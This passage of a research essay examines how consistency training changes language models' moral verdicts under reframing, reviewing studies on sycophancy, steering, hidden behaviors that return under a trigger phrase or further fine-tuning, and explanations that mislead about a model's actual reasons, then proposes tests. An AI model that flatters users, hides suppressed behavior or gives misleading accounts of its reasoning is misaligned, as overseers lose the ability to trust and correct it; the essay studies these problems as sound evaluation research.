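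The paper also gives a second definition that halves the shift. But some of the paper's average shifts exceed 1, which is possible only without halving, so the threshold probably means that 15 percentage points moved from one option to the other.

The next table shows how often verdicts on moral dilemmas flipped, with the share of clear reversals in brackets. Each framing has its own set of paraphrases for comparison.

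| Change | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-tinted narration | 38.0% (33.1%) | 33.4% (32.8%) | 42.6% (32.6%) |
| Paraphrase | 14.3% (3.2%) | 12.4% (8.4%) | 13.1% (9.7%) |
| Temporal framing | 11.5% (5.9%) | 9.9% (9.3%) | 26.1% (8.2%) |
| Paraphrase | 15.5% (2.9%) | 13.2% (9.4%) | 13.3% (8.6%) |
| Vivid framing | 12.9% (9.9%) | 9.6% (9.2%) | 12.5% (11.8%) |
| Paraphrase | 12.7% (1.0%) | 8.8% (4.3%) | 9.2% (5.3%) |

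Value-tinted narration had by far the largest effect, flipping about three times as many verdicts as paraphrasing, and most of those flips were clear reversals. Temporal framing flipped more verdicts than paraphrasing only in Qwen. In Llama, vivid framing flipped about as many verdicts as paraphrasing, but most of the vivid-framing flips were clear reversals, while nearly all the paraphrasing flips were close calls.

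Some of the effect of value-tinted narration may come from changes to the facts. In one example, the original says that sacrificing a child would certainly prevent a disaster that might end civilization. The rewritten version calls the sacrifice "the one action that will prevent it", which rules out any other way of preventing it. This added fact is a good reason to change one's mind, yet the example received the highest possible quality score, including for fidelity to the facts.

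Large shifts that left the verdict unchanged were common. Across all four domains and all three framings, they occurred in 16.9 percent of Qwen's cases, a quarter of those where the verdict held, and in 12.7 percent of Mistral's, about a sixth of those where it held. These models are small and no longer recent, but the same could happen in any model that answers with probabilities.

### Steering a model toward its stated values

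Hwang and colleagues also proposed a remedy, called VALIGN. It changes the model's computation at inference, while the model is answering, and doesn't train the model. Its results therefore show what an internal correction can do, not what consistency training does. The preparation has two steps:

1. Tell the model to set aside urgency, vividness and emotional pull, then ask which values it bases its decisions on. Record its internal state about two thirds of the way through its layers. After removing differences of style and scaling the result to length 1, this gives a "value direction" ŵ.
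2. Record the internal state at the same layer for plain and framed versions of many cases, and subtract one from the other. Find the four directions, v̂₁ to v̂₄, along which temporal and vivid framing move the state most.

When the model then answers a question, VALIGN intervenes in three ways:

1. It puts the instruction about core values before the question.
2. It moves the internal state h toward the value direction: h* = h + αŵ, where α sets the strength.
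3. It removes whatever part of the result lies along the four framing directions: h′ = h* − Σ (h* · v̂ᵢ) v̂ᵢ.

The product h* · v̂ᵢ measures how far the state extends along direction v̂ᵢ. The subtraction makes this product zero, so the framing can no longer move the state in that direction at that layer. VALIGN has no equivalent step for value-laden narration and relies on the instruction and the value direction to counter it.

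Overall flips fell from 28.6 to 13.2 percent in Llama, from 21.9 to 18.2 percent in Mistral, and from 32.3 to 21.1 percent in Qwen. In Llama, a general instruction about values in the system prompt achieved about half of this improvement, cutting flips to 20.8 percent. The removal step was essential for temporal framing, where Llama's flips rose from 30.2 to 45.6 percent without it.

#### The claim of stability inside the model

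Hwang and colleagues conclude that VALIGN produces "genuine representational stability" and does more than suppress flips. The share of stable cases rose in all three models, for example from 50.8 to 65.1 percent in Qwen. But they measured stability from the models' answers, not their internal states, so the results don't establish that the representations became stable.

Even the probabilities only partly support the claim. Clear reversals fell only slightly in two of the models, from 20.8 to 17.6 percent in Mistral and from 23.1 to 20.5 percent in Qwen. Most of Qwen's improvement came from close calls, which nearly disappeared. Under temporal framing, Llama's flips fell by more than half, but its average shift in probability fell only from 0.283 to 0.263. The strongest support comes from Llama under value-tinted narration, where the average shift fell from 0.399 to 0.206.

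The paper gives two different baselines for hidden movement in Llama, so whether VALIGN reduced it depends on which one is used. The main results report 4.3 percent before VALIGN and 4.9 percent after. An appendix reports 17.9 percent for the same untreated model, and compared with that, 4.9 percent would be a large improvement.

The researchers also tried VALIGN on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama. The flip rate fell from 86.1 to 38.2 percent overall, but under temporal framing the average shift in probability doubled, from 0.416 to 0.849. The researchers acknowledge that a larger model's preferences may move considerably even when its decisions stay the same. The starting rate of 86.1 percent is puzzling, since a model that answered by tossing a coin would flip only about half the time.

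#### What happened to accuracy

VALIGN's effect on accuracy varied by task. On triage, all three models were more accurate with VALIGN than on the framed questions without it, by 0.2 to 8.2 percentage points. Their accuracy was still 46 to 54 percent, about what guessing between two options would achieve.

On role conflicts, Qwen's accuracy rose under every framing, by up to 16.5 points, but Llama's fell under every framing, by up to 14.3 points. Llama was steadier on these cases but more often wrong by the benchmark's standard. Mistral's accuracy fell 18.8 points under value-tinted narration and changed little under the other framings. Hwang and colleagues suggest that pulling a model toward its own values can conflict with a task about weighing obligations. The paper gives no accuracy figures for moral dilemmas, where the central question is whether steadier verdicts are also better.

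### What consistency training changes inside a model

In the patching test by Irpan and colleagues, swapping in the clean activations raised the share of Gemma 2 2B's answers that avoided sycophancy from 49 to 86 percent, which indicates how much an internal correction could achieve. The researchers attribute the remaining 14 percent to factual errors, or to the model attending to the hint while generating its answer, after the patching had stopped.

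Training the same model to produce the clean activations by itself reached only 64 percent. The replacement covered every position in the prompt, but training covered only the ending that the two prompts shared, so it could have left much of the hint's effect in place. Training only the second half of the layers reached 60 percent, which suggests that sycophancy arises partly in earlier layers.

Irpan and colleagues then compared training on answers with training on activations in Gemma 3 4B. Both methods reduced sycophancy by about the same amount. Training on clean answers made those answers more likely, but the model's internal states moved further apart. Training on clean activations brought the states closer together but barely made the clean answers more likely. A model can evidently learn to resist a hint without its internal states becoming more alike.

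The distance could have grown even if the model trained on answers did not react more strongly to the hint. If the researchers plotted the activation loss, they were comparing the trained model with the original model's activations on the prompt without the hint. Any internal change during training would then add to the distance, including changes unrelated to the hint. Comparing the trained model's own activations with and without the hint would separate its reaction to the hint from those other changes.

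#### Attention and MLP layers

Each layer of a language model has two main parts. Attention gathers information from earlier tokens, and a small network called an MLP then processes each token separately. Both add their results to the *residual stream*, the running activations that Irpan's team matched. Gautam and colleagues trained models to match either the attention pattern or the values inside the MLP, and compared this with matching activations or answers.

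Researchers measured how much more often a model chose an answer when the prompt suggested it. On biases held out from training, averaged over five models, matching attention reduced this excess to 2 percent of its original size, matching activations to 4 percent, and matching MLP values to 19 percent. Training on clean answers reduced it only to 78 percent.

The three internal methods changed Gemma 3 4B in similar ways. For each method, the researchers calculated the average direction in which training had moved the internal state. In one layer, the similarity between these directions was about 0.75 in the attention output and 0.79 in the MLP output, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Answer training moved the state in an unrelated direction in that layer and in a partly opposed direction in a deeper one. All four methods acted through the residual stream, since canceling the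 change there at a later layer nearly eliminated the effect on the answers.

Gautam and colleagues conclude that answer training makes a different internal correction. That may be true, but the training barely worked on this model. The excess rose from 52.0 to 52.4 percentage points on one test and fell from 43.6 to 41.8 on another. The separate direction may therefore belong to a correction that did little to reduce sycophancy.

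In another test, the researchers copied one layer's state from a model trained on activations into the original model. On questions where the original model gave the suggested wrong answer and the trained model gave the right one, this recovered 78 percent of the improvement. They take this as a sign that the mechanism is concentrated in a few layers. But the layer was late in the network, where the state may already contain the chosen answer. If so, the test transferred the answer and revealed little about how the model reached it.

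#### Signs that the sensitivity remains

The same study tested its models on 999 other sycophancy questions, on which a model with no sycophancy would side with the user half the time. Before training, the models sided with the user about 90 percent of the time. After training, 19 of the 20 combinations of model and method still did so at least 74 percent of the time, including models that had almost stopped responding to the kind of hint used in training. This fits the view that training hides the sensitivity rather than removing it, although the questions may also measure a separate tendency that the training didn't affect.

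Some evidence suggests that sensitivity to framing is made up of separate tendencies. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) studied seven biases triggered by cues in the prompt, across five model families. Each bias had its own direction in the model's internal state, with no single direction common to all of them, and changing the state along a bias's direction changed the answers. Training against one bias may therefore leave the others in place. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) traced the signal for sycophancy to a small number of attention heads, mostly in the middle layers.

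*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) applied four consistency-training methods to two models, with 2 and 8 billion parameters. Each method weakened the effect of a cue suggesting an answer, whether the cue was right or wrong. The effect weakened mostly when the cue came before the answer options, as it had in training. None of the methods removed the internal circuit that carries the cue or taught the model when to follow it. This is the most direct evidence that consistency training can hide sensitivity without removing it, though the models were small and answered with a single letter, without reasoning first.

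These experiments all used hints in questions with known answers. They give some reason to expect the same results with moral framings, but a retelling by Dana's father changes far more of the text than a hint does, and a model may process the retelling differently.

### Behavior that training leaves recoverable

Other kinds of fine-tuning can also remove a behavior from a model's answers while leaving much of what produced it in place. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small models on an artificial language, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of its rules. The omitted rules soon vanished from the models' output, but the models could still interpret those rules in a prompt. Their internal states also still represented expressions with the same meaning similarly, whether they used omitted or kept rules.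 The ability to interpret the omitted rules faded only after orders of magnitude longer training.

The two changes also responded differently to the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Suppressing the behavior took time proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate, while losing the internal representation took time proportional to 1/η². Halving the learning rate therefore doubles the first time and quadruples the second, so a lower rate leaves a longer period in which the behavior is gone but the representation remains. Luo and colleagues attribute the slow loss of the representation to random drift in the parameters. In their experiments, a penalty that kept the parameters close to their original values could preserve the representation.

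They found the same pattern in a model that had learned English and French. When fine-tuned on English alone, it stopped writing French long before the hundredth training step. The model recovered French at once if French text returned to the training data early enough, but relearned it much less readily if the text returned later. In two models that write code, the pattern appeared only in some cases.

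Consistency training is a different procedure, so these timescales may not apply to it. But developers often keep the training short, and Pres and colleagues suggest penalizing drift from the original model to preserve its other abilities. If Luo's results apply, both precautions would also help preserve whatever made the model sensitive to framing.

A much simpler experiment shows why the absence of information from a model's output is weak evidence that the model has forgotten it. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, trained tiny networks to compress 16 features into four numbers and reconstruct them, then to stop reporting one feature. Restoring a single parameter, without changing the compressed numbers, raised the score for detecting that feature from the output from 0.505 to 0.815, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When training could also change the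 compression, the same repair failed, though more flexible detectors still found traces of the feature.

Samanta and colleagues also tried a repair that made the silenced output much larger, but mostly when the feature was absent. Anyone who tries to recover hidden sensitivity in a language model faces the same problem. Changing the model's internal state might make it side with Dana's father, but this shows hidden sensitivity only if the effect depends on who tells the story. Otherwise, the change may have pushed the model toward "wrong" regardless of the teller.

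Sometimes a particular phrase is enough to bring a behavior back. Gautam and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, with a system prompt that announced the bad behavior. The models mostly behaved well without that prompt, but the harmful behavior returned when the prompt was restored. The researchers then trained the models to respond to prompts containing the phrase with the answers they had given without it. Harmful replies fell to 2 percent or less on average, and the improvement extended to paraphrases and indirect versions of the phrase. Consistency training can thus keep a known trigger from bringing back a hidden behavior, but the developer has to know the trigger. For moral verdicts, that would mean anticipating the kinds of storytelling that bring the old verdicts back.

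Earlier work had already found that abilities suppressed by fine-tuning or deliberate "unlearning" can remain in a model. Luo and colleagues cite 2024 work by Kotha and colleagues and by Lynch and colleagues, in which other prompts could still draw out these abilities or researchers could recover them from the model's internal states. Researchers have described such fine-tuning as a thin "wrapper" around abilities that stay in place (a term unrelated to wrapped prompts). The newer experiments show that the underlying representation can eventually disappear, so finding traces of it after a short training run does not show that they would remain after a longer one.

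### Why matching internal states would not be enough

Suppose the training worked perfectly, and every framing of Dana's case produced the same internal state. If h(x) is the state for prompt x and g is a change of framing, then h(g(x)) = h(x), and the model's verdict cannot depend on the framing. But the equation doesn't determine what happens when a fact changes. If the state recorded only that Dana was breaking a promise, it would stay the same even if her father had released her from the promise.

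The shared state may also be biased. If the model sides with the narrator and the developer uses Dana's version as the clean prompt, for example, the trained model will side with Dana whoever narrates, in its activations as well as its answers. A search for leftover sensitivity to the narrator would then find none. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* gives some evidence that this can happen. Matching activations made already sycophantic models more sycophantic, although those models had also lost much of their general ability.

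A difference between internal states also doesn't prove that a verdict is badly founded. A careful adviser notices that Dana's father is telling the story, allows for his interest in the outcome, and speaks to him differently, but may still reach the same conclusion. A model that did this would need to represent the narrator. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes whether the internal state contains the relevant moral standard from whether that information affects the judgment. For framing, too, what matters is whether information about the narrator affects the verdict.

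A model may also reach the same verdict for different reasons under different framings. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) proposes the untested hypothesis that framing changes which moral features become active in a model. If so, a model might call the move permissible in Dana's version because of the gas and in her father's version because a good home has a room available. The verdicts would agree, but if the room were no longer available, the model might change its answer to him and not to her.

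## Tests that could tell better-founded verdicts from fixed ones

Neither a low flip rate nor matching internal states show what a verdict depends on. Researchers who study moral judgment in AI similarly distinguish *moral performance*, giving morally acceptable answers, from *moral competence*, giving them because of morally relevant considerations. The philosopher Joshua May helped write a roadmap for testing competence, published in *Nature* in 2026. He told his university's news service that a model can perform well without understanding (UAB Reporter, 2026); a model with fixed verdicts is one example.

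Good answers from a person are usually a sign of the abilities behind them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that this inference is problematic for language models. Yet Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar point out in *Beyond Verdicts* that existing evaluations mostly check whether a model's verdicts match human ones. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) add in *Discerning What Matters* that the usual test scenarios highlight the relevant features, so a model never has to find them or notice that something is missing.

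The table lists seven tests that measure more than whether verdicts match, along with the result each should give after consistency training. An "ordinary" model is one without this training.

| Test | Better-founded verdict | Fixed verdict | Suppressed variation | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New kinds of framing | Holds | Holds | Flips again | Run, once on a model trained on moral arguments |
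| One changed fact | Moves the right way | Stays put | Moves in some framings only | Run on ordinary models |
| Copies trained toward different answers | Copies abandon targets that the facts oppose | Each copy keeps its target | Copies keep targets only in trained framings | Proposed |
| Bad verdict given the same training | Outscores the bad verdict | Scores no better | Scores no better | Run only for other faults |
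| Stated reasons | Predict verdicts on new cases | Add little or mislead | Predict in some framings only | Run on ordinary models |
| Counterarguments | Yields to good ones only | Resists all | Yields to pressure too | Run in part on ordinary models |
| Further training, long conversations | Mostly holds | Mostly holds | Old variation returns | Run in part, mostly on other behavior |

Framing the question in new ways or training the model further can expose suppressed variation in its answers, but a fixed verdict passes both tests. Changing the facts of the case or presenting good counterarguments is a better way to expose a fixed verdict.

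### Framings that the training left out

A developer who trains a model on paraphrases, swapped options and changes of narrator should test it on kinds of framing left entirely out of training, such as Dana's story in another language or told through letters between her and her brother. If a model has been trained on a hundred paraphrases, its success on another is a poor guide to how it will answer when Dana's father tells the story.

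A test that makes only surface edits may miss many unstable verdicts. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study of Reddit cases, 37.9 percent of the dilemmas kept their verdict through surface edits but flipped when the narrator's voice changed, though the answer labels changed too. Similarly, in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, training halved the flips caused by option order but hardly changed the rate of siding with both narrators.

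This test can mislead if the new framing adds facts, because the model may then be right to change its verdict. A pass can also mislead, since a model that calls every broken promise wrong will do so in any language.

### Pairs that differ in one fact

The simplest pair for Dana's case is the original story and the version in which her father tells her to do whatever is safest. The developer should compare the probability the model gives "permissible" in each version, because a model that already favored the move in the original would give the same verdict in both.

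The test also needs a third version with an irrelevant sentence in the same place, because a model may react to any addition. Suppose the father's remark raises the probability of "permissible" from 40 to 65 percent, but a sentence about his lunch raises it to 60. Only 5 of the 25 percentage points would then be due to what he said about safety.

May and his coauthors recommend building such substitutions into every test question. For example, deceiving a spouse is more acceptable if it is for a surprise party, but not if it happens on a Tuesday. They also want unfamiliar cases, because models' training data includes the standard dilemmas and commentary on them.

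Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, combined reworded cases with changed facts. They gave nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, three situations with two defensible options:

- A monitoring system detects a chemical leak and can intervene before the legal review is finished.
- A support agent can recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer.
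- A bank's assistant can explain a data policy or just link to it.

Each situation had five paraphrases and five levels of stakes, and each model was given every combination 100 times. Other versions resolved the dilemma, for example by having a manager authorize the intervention.

Libert and colleagues found that paraphrasing a scenario without changing its stakes shifted how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose an action by as much as 99 percentage points. For eight of the nine models, the largest swing was over 50 points. Madur found at most one flip in ten pairs of paraphrases, but Libert and colleagues rewrote whole scenarios, chose cases without an obvious answer, and reported each model's largest swing.

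The models mostly responded sensibly to the stakes. Claude recommended the upgrade 96 percent of the time when it cost almost nothing and 2 percent when it cost half the customer's pension. Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large hardly changed their rates. The researchers scored this part roughly as N/T, where N is the net change from the lowest to the highest stakes and T is the total movement along the way. The score falls when a rate goes up and down, but a fixed verdict gets the full score because its rate never moves.

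The settled versions catch it. If c is the share of them on which the model picks the option that everyone prefers and the authorities permit, the score is

P = 2c − 1

A model that always does the same thing gets half of the settled versions right, so P is 0. The overall score is a root of the product of P and the other scores, so it is also 0.

Claude came fairly close to a fixed verdict in the bank scenario. It explained the policy at every level of stakes, and sometimes still did so after the legal team had reported errors in the documents and the customer had asked to read the policy online. Its P was 0.43, which means it chose correctly in about 72 percent of the settled versions. GPT-5.4 had a perfect P in the same scenario, but its verdicts were unstable when the dilemma was open.

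This part measures obedience to some extent. A manager's permission settled some of the dilemmas, so a model that just follows the latest authority would do well on those. Pairs like the one about Dana's father avoid this problem, but people disagree more about what those pairs should show.

### Copies trained toward different answers

Nobody appears to have run this test on moral verdicts. It tests the training method more than any one model, and is meant to show whether anything besides the developer's choice of target determines which verdicts a model gives after training.

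One test would use 100 disputed cases that the model, before consistency training, judges "permissible" under one framing and "wrong" under another. Researchers would make ten copies of the model and, for each case, train five randomly chosen copies to answer "permissible" and the other five to answer "wrong". Without random assignment, one copy might be trained to answer "permissible" on every case and learn only to repeat it. The researchers would then test every copy on the same cases, using framings left out of the training.

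The following results are invented. Suppose that in 80 of the 100 cases, at least nine of the ten copies give the same verdict. Since five copies had each target, at least four must have departed from theirs in each of those cases, so something other than the target is affecting the verdicts. If the copies instead split five to five in nearly all the cases, each keeping its own target, then only the target determines the verdicts, and the stability of any one copy is evidence only of which framing the developer picked.

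The results can be summarized as the share of verdicts that match each copy's own target. This share is 100 percent if the targets decide everything and 50 percent if all the copies agree on every case. If the copies agree on 30 cases and keep their targets on the other 70, it is 85 percent. The list of cases is more useful than the share because the developer can see which verdicts could just as easily have gone the other way.

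The result depends on how hard the developer trains. A large model can memorize 100 answers, and then every copy will keep the answer it was trained to give, whatever the facts. The experiment should include some clear cases, also trained in both directions, such as whether Dana may lock her father in the house for a week to save money. If the copies keep even the bad answers to these, the training was too strong for the test to be informative. If they give up the bad answers to the clear cases but keep both answers to the disputed ones, the disputed verdicts do seem to come from the training targets.

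Language models can probably be trained to hold many different moral views. Del Pinal and colleagues trained versions of one small model on different moral theories, and each version took up the wider beliefs of its theory. Models that follow opposite policies can also do almost equally well on tests of structure. In the bank scenario, Kimi K2.6 usually followed the instruction to link to the policy, while Claude almost always explained the policy. Libert and colleagues gave them overall scores of 0.80 and 0.81, respectively.

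Agreement among the copies would not prove that their verdict is right. They all start from the same pretraining, and if it left them with a tendency to condemn broken promises, they may all return to it. Copies of another company's model would be only a partial check, because different models share many errors. Asking half of the questions in the negative would help by exposing a preference for one word, and it would also help to change the facts in the cases where the copies agree. A split among the copies would not prove that the training failed, since some disputed cases may have no best verdict.

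### A plainly bad verdict given the same training

A low flip rate, a thoughtful tone and detailed reasons can all make a model's moral answers look good. A control experiment can show which of these are evidence that a verdict is well founded. The developer first trains a second model to hold a plainly bad verdict, for example that a daughter may empty her confused father's bank account because he will never notice. The developer then gives this model the same consistency training as the model under evaluation and runs the same tests on both.

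Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model under evaluation and the control both change their verdict 2 percent of the time when the question is reworded, and that readers find their answers equally thoughtful. Neither feature is evidence of a well-founded verdict, because the control's bad verdict has them too. Suppose also that changing the facts changes the verdict as it should in 85 percent of pairs for the model under evaluation and 40 percent for the control. The model under evaluation is then about twice as likely to pass such a pair, so a pass is modest evidence in its favor.

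The nearest precedent is *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, but none of the faults its researchers installed was a moral verdict on a case.

Installing a fault can damage a model in other ways, which would make the control look worse than it should. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b to follow planted hints to wrong answers, and its accuracy on exam questions without hints fell from 57.5 to 45.5 percent. A second control with an acceptable verdict installed by the same method would help. If both controls do badly on changed facts, the installation is probably the cause.

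The test is also better at discrediting a sign than at confirming one, because an installed verdict may be easier to expose than the mistakes developers need to find. A model that learned a bad verdict from its training text would have picked up supporting beliefs along with it, and an installed verdict may lack those.

### Whether stated reasons predict new verdicts

If the model condemns Dana because she made a promise, it should be more lenient toward a daughter who made none. A reader who knows the model's reason should therefore be better at guessing its next verdict. If the verdict is fixed, the stated reason doesn't affect it, and readers who rely on that reason will make wrong guesses.

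Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this idea into a measure. Other language models predict how the model will answer a slightly different case, first knowing only its answer to the original case and then knowing its explanation too. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

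If explanations raise the predictors' accuracy from 70 to 79 percent, the score is 0.09/0.30, or 30 percent.

The study tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and members of the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Most cases asked for predictions about things like heart disease or income, but one of the seven datasets contained moral dilemmas about unavoidable car crashes. Explanations provided 11 to 37 percent of the possible improvement. A model's own explanations helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer, including stronger models, so they seem to contain some self-knowledge.

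But 5 to 15 percent of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one crash dilemma, GPT-5.2 could let a car hit four men or make it swerve into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle against taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men. Both verdicts spared the women, and the stated principle played no part in either. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

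Tests of a consistency-trained model should include cases close to the point where its verdict might change. If the model answers "wrong" in every case, the predictors will soon guess "wrong" every time without reading any explanation. Their accuracy is then nearly perfect without the explanations, and a score that divides by their small remaining error rate becomes unreliable.

*RFEval* (2026) also requires that the stated reasoning influence the answer, which it checks by inserting contrary reasoning. Reading the reasons alone is a weaker test. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) warns that good moral reasoning can be hard to tell from rhetoric that justifies a verdict afterwards, and that companies increasingly encrypt their models' reasoning.

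A model can report its reasons accurately even when they are bad reasons. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) trained models to write reasoning from which others could predict their answers. In one example, the trained model said it was deferring to the user's opinion and then did so. This disclosure helps anyone supervising the model, but it doesn't make the answer any less sycophantic.

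### Good and bad counterarguments

Suppose the model tells Dana that moving her father would be wrong. One user replies that a gas explosion could kill the neighbors, and another replies that the whole family is counting on the model to say yes. A model with a better-founded verdict should take the first reply seriously and give the second little weight. A model with a fixed verdict would resist both, and many sycophancy tests would score that as a success.

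Guo and Cui (2026), in *BeliefScope*, separate the two influences by testing a model with relevant evidence, with pressure that adds no relevant fact, with both, and with neither. They compare each message with a neutral or uninformative one, to allow for the effect of adding any text. Suppose the model's probability of "permissible" is 40 percent with neither, 70 with the evidence, 60 with the pressure and 85 with both. These numbers are invented. The effect of each influence is its average with and without the other:

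Evidence: ½ [(70 − 40) + (85 − 60)] = 27.5 points

Pressure: ½ [(60 − 40) + (85 − 70)] = 17.5 points

This model responds to evidence, but it also gives in to pressure. A model with a fixed verdict would score near zero on both.

Guo and Cui tried the design on small models, with cases from fields such as medicine, law and engineering. The differences between models often changed with the answer format or the choice of neutral message, so a single setup is not enough. Some instructions to resist pressure made a model's answers shift against the pressure. An average effect of zero can therefore hide shifts toward the pressure in some cases and against it in others.

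#### Pressure without arguments

Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, compared how nine mostly older models answered moral and factual questions under pressure. They told the models, without giving a reason, that experts or most people favored one answer. On factual questions, models corrected a wrong answer under a helpful nudge 40 percent of the time and abandoned a right one under a misleading nudge 32 percent of the time. On moral questions, both figures were 37 percent. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models cannot distinguish good moral pressure from bad.

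That conclusion is doubtful. Before any nudge, the models matched the benchmark's moral labels only 50.3 percent of the time, and random guessing would match 50 percent. If a model's answers are unrelated to the labels, a "helpful" nudge only pushes it toward an arbitrary option, so helpful and misleading nudges should work equally well however discerning the model is. In the experiment by Alizadeh and colleagues, small models did much better on everyday cases from the same benchmark, so the wording or format of the questions may explain the near-chance result. Kim and Flanigan also looked at questions on which at least seven models agreed, but they didn't require those answers to match the labels, so this check has the same problem.

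#### Arguments of different strength

In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, place themselves on a seven-point scale for 78 moral dilemmas, then read an argument for a position one to six steps away. Most models were willing to adopt nearby positions but seldom adopted distant ones. Claude never adopted a position four or more steps away in 157 trials, though all the models moved somewhat toward the distant positions.

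Weaker arguments for distant positions might have explained this, so the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the eight models, rate the arguments for persuasiveness and clarity. Adjusting for those ratings, and for length and tone, changed the estimated effect of distance by only 3 to 19 percent, so the rated quality of the arguments doesn't explain most of the effect. The effect may be reasonable, since a sensible person also wants a better argument before making a bigger change. Models also gave a position more weight when the prompt presented it as their own earlier answer, which is harder to defend.

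In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had one model try to persuade another over ten rounds, on moral dilemmas and on whether to answer risky requests. GPT-5 changed its stated position 73 percent of the time when the persuader relied on information, and 64 percent of the time when it relied on the opinions of prominent people. Claude 4 Sonnet distinguished more between the two, changing its position 27 percent of the time for information and 15 percent for prominent opinions. DeepSeek V3.1 changed its position slightly more often for prominent opinions than for information. These figures probably understate the difference between the two techniques, because a persuader told to cite famous people may also include good arguments.

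None of these experiments varied only the quality of a moral argument. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) used political arguments that an earlier study had classed as strong or weak, and most of the models it tested did not reliably tell them apart. A moral version could give the model two arguments for the same conclusion, of equal length and from the same person. One argument for moving Dana's father might describe the danger to the neighbors, and the other might describe the home's pleasant garden. A well-founded verdict should shift more in response to the argument about danger.

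### Whether old variation comes back

If training has only suppressed a model's sensitivity to framing, a little more training on something else may bring it back. This matters in practice as well as for diagnosis, because companies often retrain their models and customers fine-tune them.

The experiment with planted hints included such a test. After training the models not to follow hints, He and colleagues trained them further, either on the data that had caused the hint-following or on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples. Ordinary fine-tuning had cut hint-following in gpt-oss-20b from 70.3 to 5.9 percent, but the researchers report that behavior suppressed this way often returns easily. Their own method, which starts the model partway through a bad answer and rewards it for recovering, cut the rate to 2.0 percent, and the improvement lasted longer in most settings. In one smaller model,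 however, ordinary fine-tuning held up better when the model was retrained on a large amount of the data that had caused the hint-following.

If the old behavior returns, that alone doesn't show that the training merely hid it. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, argue from a mathematical model and experiments that later training can reverse good behavior as well as bad, especially when the earlier training examples were very similar to each other. Later training might therefore reverse a well-founded verdict too. They also found that models relearn a behavior faster than they first learned it, even after it has faded from their answers.

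The test would be more informative with a comparison model that is similar but never had the bias toward narrators. If the bias returned in the original model after, say, 50 training examples, and the comparison model needed 500 to acquire it, that would be good evidence that some of the bias had survived. If both models needed about 500, the further training probably created the bias afresh.

The result also depends on the kind of further training used. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) found that a model's trained concern for animals weakened after training in helpfulness but survived training in coding. A developer who tested only with coding examples could easily overestimate how durable a moral verdict is.

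#### Long conversations

Conversations can change a model's answers without retraining. Geng and colleagues found that after ten rounds of debate, GPT-5 had changed 54.7 percent of its stated positions and Claude 4 Sonnet 24.9 percent. These were ordinary models, and the figures combine moral dilemmas with questions about risky requests. Some of the changes may have been justified, because a debate contains arguments.

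A developer looking for suppressed variation would do better to fill the conversation with material irrelevant to the verdict. Dana might spend an hour getting help with her taxes and chatting about her week before she asks about the care home. If the model now sides with her more often than it does when a stranger asks, the conversation has made it sensitive again to who is telling the story. The conversations should vary in length, and the model should have to act as well as answer. In the persuasion experiments, the models' stated positions changed early, but their choices of action kept changing as the conversation went on.

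### What the tests take for granted

Three of the tests rest on moral judgments that the developer must make: which facts should change a verdict, which verdict is plainly bad, and which counterarguments are good. A sensible precaution is to use judgments that people with very different moral views accept, such as that emptying a confused man's bank account is wrong. But those are easy cases, and a model may weigh the facts well in them while giving fixed verdicts on disputed ones.

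Even a modest-looking test item can depend on a disputed moral judgment. The pair with the father's remark, for example, depends on the judgment that he can still release Dana from her promise. May and his coauthors doubt that any clever test can solve this problem, since morality varies across cultures, and they suggest an international effort to develop tests for particular cultures. A developer can at least publish the test items with the scores, so that critics can see which moral judgments the items depend on.

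Each test also loses much of its value as evidence once developers train on it. A model trained on many pairs like Dana's might learn that a sentence of the form "he told her to" usually makes an act permissible, without learning anything about consent. Libert and colleagues warn that the easiest way to raise their score may be to follow rigid rules with a few explicit exceptions, and they advise against using the score as a reward. Choosing among finished models by their scores also weakens the evidence, though less. If a company trains twenty versions and releases the one with the best score, part of that score is luck.

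Training on changed facts may still be worthwhile, since few other methods could teach a model when to change its verdict. The developer would then need to test the model on different facts, in different kinds of cases, to find out whether the training had worked.
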